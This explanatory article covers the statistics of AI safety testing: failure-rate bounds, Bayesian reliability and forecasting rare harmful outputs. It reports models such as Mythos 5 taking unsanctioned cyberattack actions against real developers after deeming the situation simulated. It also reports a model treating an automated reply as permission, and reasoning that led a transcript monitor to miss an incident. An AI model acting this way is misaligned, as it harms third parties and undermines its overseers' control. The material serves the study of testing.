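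Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly recommends that outside testers state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, as it was in the July incidents, a model that discovers a connection has no instruction against using it. The company also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for workarounds.

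No human was present to respond, which was also part of the condition. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received a standard automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. A company that lets agents run overnight with a similar automatic reply would recreate this part of the test.

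### The same behavior at very different rates

The rate that someone quotes for these behaviors depends heavily on which runs they count.

| Runs counted | Runs with serious unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's exercise, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
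| AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 82% |

The rows use somewhat different definitions of a serious action and cover different models, so they don't measure the same quantity. Most of the spread probably comes from how many runs included the triggering condition, an obstructed task combined with an open connection. The top two rows are close to marginal rates for Anthropic's testing, where few runs included it. The bottom row is a conditional rate because every run included it.

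The marginal rate in real use also depends on how often the condition arises there, as with the agent that finds a password. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind its own simulated results arise in real use.

Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also points out that cybersecurity tests reward persistence in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. These are good reasons to expect the condition to be more common in such tests than elsewhere. But the results on ordinary coding tasks are a reason not to assume it occurs only in cybersecurity tests, and AISI (2026) notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision.

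Closing an internet connection makes the condition rarer without changing what the model would do if it arose again. Training can make the behavior less likely when the condition does arise, which may be why Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5.

### How far the simulated rates carry over

A conditional rate for a broad condition C, such as "a hard task, failed attempts and apparent internet access", is itself an average:

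r(C) = Σ D(x | C) · r(x),

where D(x | C) is how common each specific situation x is among those that fit the description. In the simulations, the people and models writing the scenarios determined these proportions. Souly and colleagues told the scenario-writing model what kinds of situation were likely to produce the behavior. Anthropic's simulated environment adapted during each run to try to draw out misbehavior, so Anthropic expects its rates to be higher than a fixed environment would give. Real situations that fit the same description could have a much lower average.

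Selecting scenarios matters less for comparisons. Souly and colleagues chose their ten scenarios from early tests and used the same ones with and without the scope sentence, so the selection raised the starting rate but does not explain the drop. Because of the selection, the scope sentence might have a smaller or larger effect in other scenarios.

The models may also have behaved worse because they recognized the simulation. In every harmful capture-the-flag run that Anthropic reviewed, the model treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's higher rate, but they can't say how much.

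Models sometimes call a real environment simulated, which weakens this objection. Mythos 5 gave the same justification during the real incident, and it was wrong. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged about 1% of it that way. GPT-6 Astra dismissed a string of characters as fake because it thought the string was 63 characters long, when it was 64.

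In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's own incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehavior in simulations as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. That seems right for judging whether the tendency exists, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

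However, some of AISI's simulated runs used up their budget while the agent was still stuck at an earlier stage, so the 29% and 6% are lower limits on what longer runs would have shown. Runs cut short this way are censored observations, which need their own statistical methods. The real Mythos 5 run also stopped early, reaching its time limit while the model was preparing another malicious package.

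All these rates describe models without their usual filters. Anthropic estimates that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate system that reviews transcripts afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. The system flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% after Anthropic removed it.

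According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 without these filters outside of testing, to invited organizations for defensive security work. The unfiltered rates are therefore more relevant to those users than to the general public.

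## What a test with no failures establishes

Five of the seven models in AISI's cybersecurity exercise took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, and models with that failure rate would still get through 44 independent runs without an incident about 28% of the time. A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can't show that it is zero.

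### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with the same probability R in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − R)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded up. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

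| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% | 66 million |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose failure rate is above the limit will pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit also depends on what else the tester knows about the model, so it need not be 95%.

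The true rate can also be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. The agent that misuses an administrator password in 5 of every million sessions would usually pass a 10,000-session test, and the tester would report a limit 60 times higher than the true rate. The limit covers only the failures that the grader looks for, and estimating how many other kinds of failure remain takes different methods.

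### Adding prior beliefs

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that testers often want, but it requires them to state their beliefs before the test. Let f(x) describe how plausible each failure rate x seemed beforehand. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is at most b is

P(R ≤ b | n clean trials) = ∫₀ᵇ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx.

If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before the test, this equals 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. Other priors can give very different answers. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) compare three assessors who all expect an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but spread their beliefs differently. The last column below applies the formula to 10,000 clean trials.

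| Prior distribution | Prior chance that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Expected rate after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 1 in 110,000 |

The third assessor thought the system was probably excellent but had a small chance of being very bad. A test with no failures makes a very bad system much less likely, so that assessor's expected failure rate falls sharply. The same test changes the first assessor's expected rate much less, because the first assessor had put little weight on extremely low rates.

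The Bayesian method can also predict future performance. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m trials will all be clean after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is about one half, and the chance that the next billion will all be clean is about 1 in 100,000.

### Why testing can't demonstrate very low rates

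Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the corresponding result for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no useful prior knowledge should put the chance of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). To conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, that observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure.

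Strong prior beliefs can reduce the amount of testing needed, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only a thousand. One prior that allows this conclusion already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

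In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save enough time. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

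Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true joint rate could be once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, and a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. An AI developer also assumes independence when multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's miss rate.

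The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. Developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so time is less of an obstacle than it was for flight software. But if a model handles a billion queries a day, a million clean trials still allow up to about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 3 billion clean trials, all of them graded correctly. Tail forecasting is an attempt to learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing, which a count of failures ignores.

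### Allowing for vague prior beliefs

Few experts can say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from them, then calculates the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the single statement "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%."

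Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of belief falls on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand, meaning the next time the system has to act, is then about 1.05%. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails and reduce the worst-case chance to 0.057%. But more demands without a failure can never bring it below 0.05%, because the expert didn't say how likely any lower rate was.

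This floor disappears if the expert assigns any nonzero probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program whose designers have proved parts of it correct. It is much harder to defend for a language model, which draws its outputs at random and usually assigns bad ones at least a tiny probability.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much extra testing this caution requires. In their example, an assessor wants to claim about a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free demands. The researchers then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and searched for the worst prior that matched them. The requirement rose to between about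 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the boundary between the upper two ranges.

A failure during testing further increases the number of demands required. Developers who find a failure may fix its cause and restart the count from zero, and AI developers can do much the same by retraining a model on the prompts it failed. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then doubles the total to 9,229 demands. If the system failed on the tenth demand and the developer restarted the count, testing would stop after a total of 4,612.

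### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur applies similar reasoning to tests of AI models by comparing two possibilities: a risky model that fails at rate p₁ and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio for a clean test is

Λ = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ,

the chance that the risky model would pass divided by the chance that the acceptable one would. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong reassurance.

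Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift these odds within a fixed testing budget. No result is more reassuring than a clean one, so Λ limits how much the test can reassure us. Rescoring or combining the same results can't raise that limit.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the risky model fails at a rate of 0.001 and the acceptable one at 0.0005, a run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely with the risky model as with the acceptable one. Someone who began with even odds would still think there was a 44% chance that the model was the risky one. The table shows how many prompts without a failure it takes to get stronger evidence when the risky model fails twice as often as the acceptable one.

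| Failure rate of the risky model | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The amount of reassurance needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the level of reassurance in the last column.

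Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 prompts. If the risky model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from even that test can't halve the odds that the model is the risky one. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare harms, rather than on ever larger sets of prompts. This advice matters more than the exact threshold, which depends on the size of the test. Large developers can already run a million trials, which would lower the threshold to about 1.4 in a million.

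### One failure against a clean sheet

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than no failures, depending on how many failures we would expect from each model. The next table uses Kaur's results for 520 prompts to show the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 toward acceptable | 6.8 toward acceptable |
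| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 toward acceptable | 1.8 toward acceptable |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 toward acceptable | 1.5 toward risky |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 toward acceptable | 1.99 toward risky |

In the bottom row, both models would almost certainly pass, so passing barely distinguishes them. A failure is twice as likely from the risky model, so seeing one roughly doubles the odds that the model is risky. In the top row, the risky model would produce about five failures on average and the acceptable one between two and three. Seeing none is strong evidence for the acceptable model. Even seeing one favors it, because either model would usually produce more. With 520 prompts, when the risky model's rate is about 1.3 in 1,000, seeing no failures favors the acceptable model as strongly as seeing one favors the risky model.

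This comparison is only about rates. For a capability claim, one reproducible example still outweighs any clean sheet.

### Tests that tell safe and unsafe models apart

The same formula works for any procedure, including attacks by skilled testers, if p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the procedure produces a failure in risky and acceptable models. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful attack then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much, if risky models fail at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and acceptable ones at 0.0005.

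If the attack succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. If it succeeds against 90% of one kind and 85% of the other, even five failed attacks are weaker evidence than the single failure above. Testers often report only the first of these rates, which is 90% in all three cases.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise is a rough example of a test that can tell two models apart. Mythos 5 showed the tested behavior in 82% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did in 33%. If a tester had an unlabeled copy of one of them, a single run without the behavior would favor Mythos 5.1 by a factor of 0.67/0.18, or 3.7.

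To measure how well a test distinguishes models that have a problem from models that don't, testers need a positive control, a model that they know has the problem. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognizes that it is being tested and the control did not. Testers must also count only independent trials, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the last response, has carried out one trial.

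### When trials resemble one another

Test writers often make thousands of prompts by filling in a much smaller number of templates. If a model handles one prompt from a template safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each adds less information than a fresh prompt would. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. For 10,000 runs built from 100 templates with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the effective sample is about 200. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

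That figure is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how failures cluster. It is about right if a few templates produce failures half the time and the rest never do, as might happen with a sharp cue. After a hundred clean templates, up to 3% of all such templates could still be bad, which would give an overall failure rate of up to 1.5%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which treats each template's failure rate as a draw from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, it gives a limit of about 0.6%. Testers need other evidence to choose between these models and to estimate the correlation, because a clean test has no failures to compare.

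Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. Kaur cites a 2023 test in which Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That gives a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%, but the published figures don't show the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Runs can also affect each other directly, as some of the Mythos 5 runs did in AISI's exercise.

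When test outcomes depend on one another, a long record without failures can be almost worthless as evidence. In the extreme case that Salako and Zhao describe, the first outcome determines all the others. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, whether the test has ten trials or ten million.

Salako and Zhao also calculate the lowest confidence an assessor could justify while allowing some chance that successes cluster. As clean trials accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks, and then falls toward zero. Even a very good system would fail sooner or later if the trials were independent, so an extremely long clean record begins to suggest that something else is preventing failures from showing up, such as test cases that are too easy or a grader that misses failures.

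*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that a few failures among a very large number of successful miles can eventually justify more confidence in a self-driving car than no failures would, because the failures show that the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated. AI testers can get part of this benefit without waiting for a real failure by mixing in transcripts from a model known to misbehave and checking that the grader catches them.

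### The limit that more trials can't remove

Every number so far applies only to the test distribution. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. They observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The test prompts therefore don't represent ordinary use, although they may still resemble real attackers' requests, as their designers intended.

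A tester can extend the limit to real use by assuming that no condition is more than W times as common there as in the test. Because the marginal rate is a sum over conditions, the rate in use is then at most W times the rate in the test, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3W/n. If real agents come across administrator passwords ten times as often as test agents do, W is at least 10, and the limit from 10,000 sessions without a failure rises from 0.03% to at least 0.3%.

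If a condition never occurs in the test, no value of W is large enough, and the tester has to allow for the model failing every time the condition arises. Suppose 1% of real conversations include a file attachment, and the test had none but otherwise matched real use. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 1.03%. A million such trials would lower that limit only to just over 1%.

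## Forecasting the worst case in a large deployment from a small test

Counting only failures hides differences between the queries a model refuses. A model might give harmful instructions once in 10,000 tries for one query and once in a billion for another, but a tester who samples one answer to each will almost certainly see two refusals. In a small test, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries and extend that trend to the size of a deployment.

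The method takes the elicitation probability of each of m test queries and forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries, where n is much larger than m. It assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution and that the trend among the riskiest test queries continues among the riskiest deployment queries.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

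The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query by repeated sampling. If the behavior is one exact output, testers can multiply its token probabilities instead, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ), the survival function, is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
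4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line fitted to the probabilities would eventually rise above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The score has no upper limit, and along its line it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor.

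Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest query (the top 1%) has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest (the top 0.1%) has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points rather than fitting it to all ten of the highest scores. If −log p keeps falling by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecasts are as follows.

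| Queries | −log p of the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Chance of at least one failure, with one output per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | 70% |

The third column is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It matters most when an attacker can find the best query and send it repeatedly.

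The last column is the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The figures in the table assume that the less risky queries follow the same line. At 100,000 queries, the aggregate risk is about six times the worst-query risk, because the small probabilities of many queries add up. For comparison, 1,000 single answers without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

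Jones and colleagues also forecast the *behavior frequency*, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. Testers find the number of queries at which the line reaches τ, and the frequency is about one divided by that number. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so about 1 query in 2.6 million would produce the behavior at least 10% of the time.

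### Why the highest scores might follow a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in samples. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, covers the maximum of a large sample. Under fairly general conditions, this maximum approximately follows one of three types of distribution after rescaling, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One type arises from heavy tails, in which extreme values are relatively common, and another from values with a fixed upper limit. The third is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function is

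S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) for large ψ,

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Taking the logarithm gives a straight line with slope −1/β, which is why Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

They expect the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training. As developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching through more queries for the one with the highest probability is also a kind of optimization, so a similar relationship might hold, though the analogy doesn't prove it.

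Even when the theorem applies, a straight line fitted to the highest scores in a small test can give a wrong forecast at deployment size. Normally distributed scores, for example, have maximums of the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of their survival function keeps curving and never becomes a straight line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues removed queries that gave away the answer, then measured how likely a model was to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, before its training as an assistant. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

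A second experiment studied misaligned choices in ordinary use. The researchers combined 21 fields of work with various tones and levels of detail to generate about 100,000 system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a model. With these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of picking the misaligned option.

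The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
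| Behavior frequency, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Jones and colleagues' forecasts for harmful instructions had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but most were closer than that. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. Across all sizes, 72% were, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably had little practical importance, because the probabilities were often extremely small. The researchers plot them on a scale that starts at 10⁻⁴⁰, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

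Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk of harmful instructions in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline did especially badly on behavior frequency because the line is so flat that a modest error in the height of the tail greatly changes how many queries it takes to reach a given threshold.

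A model can phrase the same harmful instructions in many ways, so one exact sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

In the cases that matter most to a developer, no test query succeeded more than half the time but some deployment query did. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three quarters of these cases. Its average error was 0.15 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.73 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query.

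The compute needed for sampling limits this version of the method. A hundred answers per query can't measure a probability of 1 in 10,000, let alone 1 in a million. Estimates that take less compute would help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding its estimates into this forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has already used importance sampling on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict how often the worst of the remaining queries would pass various risk thresholds.

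The results on misaligned choices are less impressive than they look in the table. A developer would need a forecast in the cases where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. In those cases, the forecast probability was off by an average of 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers across ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that answers to two-option questions may not match what a model does in an open-ended task.

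The researchers also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The testers here were other AI models. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer, better ones with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts were right about which option would find the riskier query in 63% of 223 settings, only slightly better than the 54% achieved by always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

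These trials only covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since each tenfold increase extends the line by the same amount. However, ten scores from a 1,000-query test cover a single tenfold range, and a forecast for a billion queries would extend the line across six more. The method also doesn't give a range of uncertainty or identify the dangerous queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates a behavior's probability and characterizes the prompts most likely to cause it.

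### Why forecasts are usually a little too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the forecast's errors come from. For a test of M inputs and a deployment of N, they show that

forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G + a remainder,

where T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term. The remainder is small for some kinds of tail, though not for very heavy tails or for scores with a fixed maximum.

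The rank term would exist even if the scores followed a perfect line. To draw the line, a tester must assign a rarity to each of the top scores. The standard rule treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event and the tenth-highest as roughly a 1-in-100 event. The true rarity of the highest score varies a lot from sample to sample, but on the graph's logarithmic scale it averages about 1 in 1,800. The tenth-highest is only slightly rarer than the rule assumes. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too fast as queries become rarer.

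The direction of the fit adds to this, because Jones and colleagues predict rarity from the score and then solve for the score. Unless the points lie exactly on a line, this gives a steeper rise than predicting the score from rarity would.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the average size of the resulting error. For scores with a perfectly straight tail, the forecast is too high by the amount that one would expect if the deployment were larger than it is:

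| Deployment size relative to the test | The average forecast suits a deployment this many times too large |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 9.6 |

In the worked example, moving along the line from 100,000 to 460,000 queries raises the worst-query risk from 1.7% to 4.4%. This upward bias fits Jones and colleagues' red-teaming experiment, where forecasts tended to be too high and the excess grew as they extrapolated further.

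Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a forecast that errs on the high side provides an unreliable safety margin, because the size of the margin depends on the number of points in the fit, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail. They prefer an accurate forecast to which a developer can add a chosen margin. They also derive corrections that remove the average bias, but large random errors remain. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, the typical error after correction is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 14.

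### Why they are sometimes far too low

The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the true tail is lighter than the line assumes, so that scores level off among rarer queries, and too low if the tail is heavier. The log-normal baseline often underestimated, which suggests that the tails Jones and colleagues measured were heavier than a bell curve's.

Curvature leaves some trace in the test scores, but the occupancy term may leave none, because it comes from a rare kind of input that appears in the deployment but not in the test. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time, and all other queries follow the line in the worked example. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the trick, and the tester would then forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries. The deployment would contain about ten uses of the trick, and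 the true worst-query risk would be 90%.

Drawing the line better would not fix this. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, when a model's risk on rare inputs is largely unrelated to its risk on common ones, no method can forecast the rare failures from common inputs alone. The tester needs a larger or better-chosen test. By the rule of three, a test needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including the trick at least once.

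This can happen even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as they do in the example. The problem can be worse if the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. Checking that a test resembles real use on average therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the worst case.

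They also found the problem in real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for a deployment of 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

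Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem partly because they used a single set of instructions to generate all the queries about a given substance, which probably made the queries more alike than those of real users. The 86% success rate is good evidence for forecasts within one such family of queries. The WildChat result is a reason not to expect the same accuracy on mixed traffic, though it concerns one dataset and a fairly mild behavior.

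### Training a model so that forecasts work

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Ordinary safety training may lower the risk of every input without changing the shape of the risk distribution's tail, so the forecast can still miss the worst case. At each step of their training, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst case in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

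One danger is that a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would make the model more predictable by raising an input's risk.

The researchers tried this on a password game. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a password and tells the model never to reveal it, and each query tries to extract it. Three of the 935 queries for each password end in text that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. A random test set of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of containing none of the three, so the original model's forecasts were usually too low. Training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. Training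 the model only to lower its risk and correcting the original forecasts with a formula each reduced the error by a factor of less than 6.

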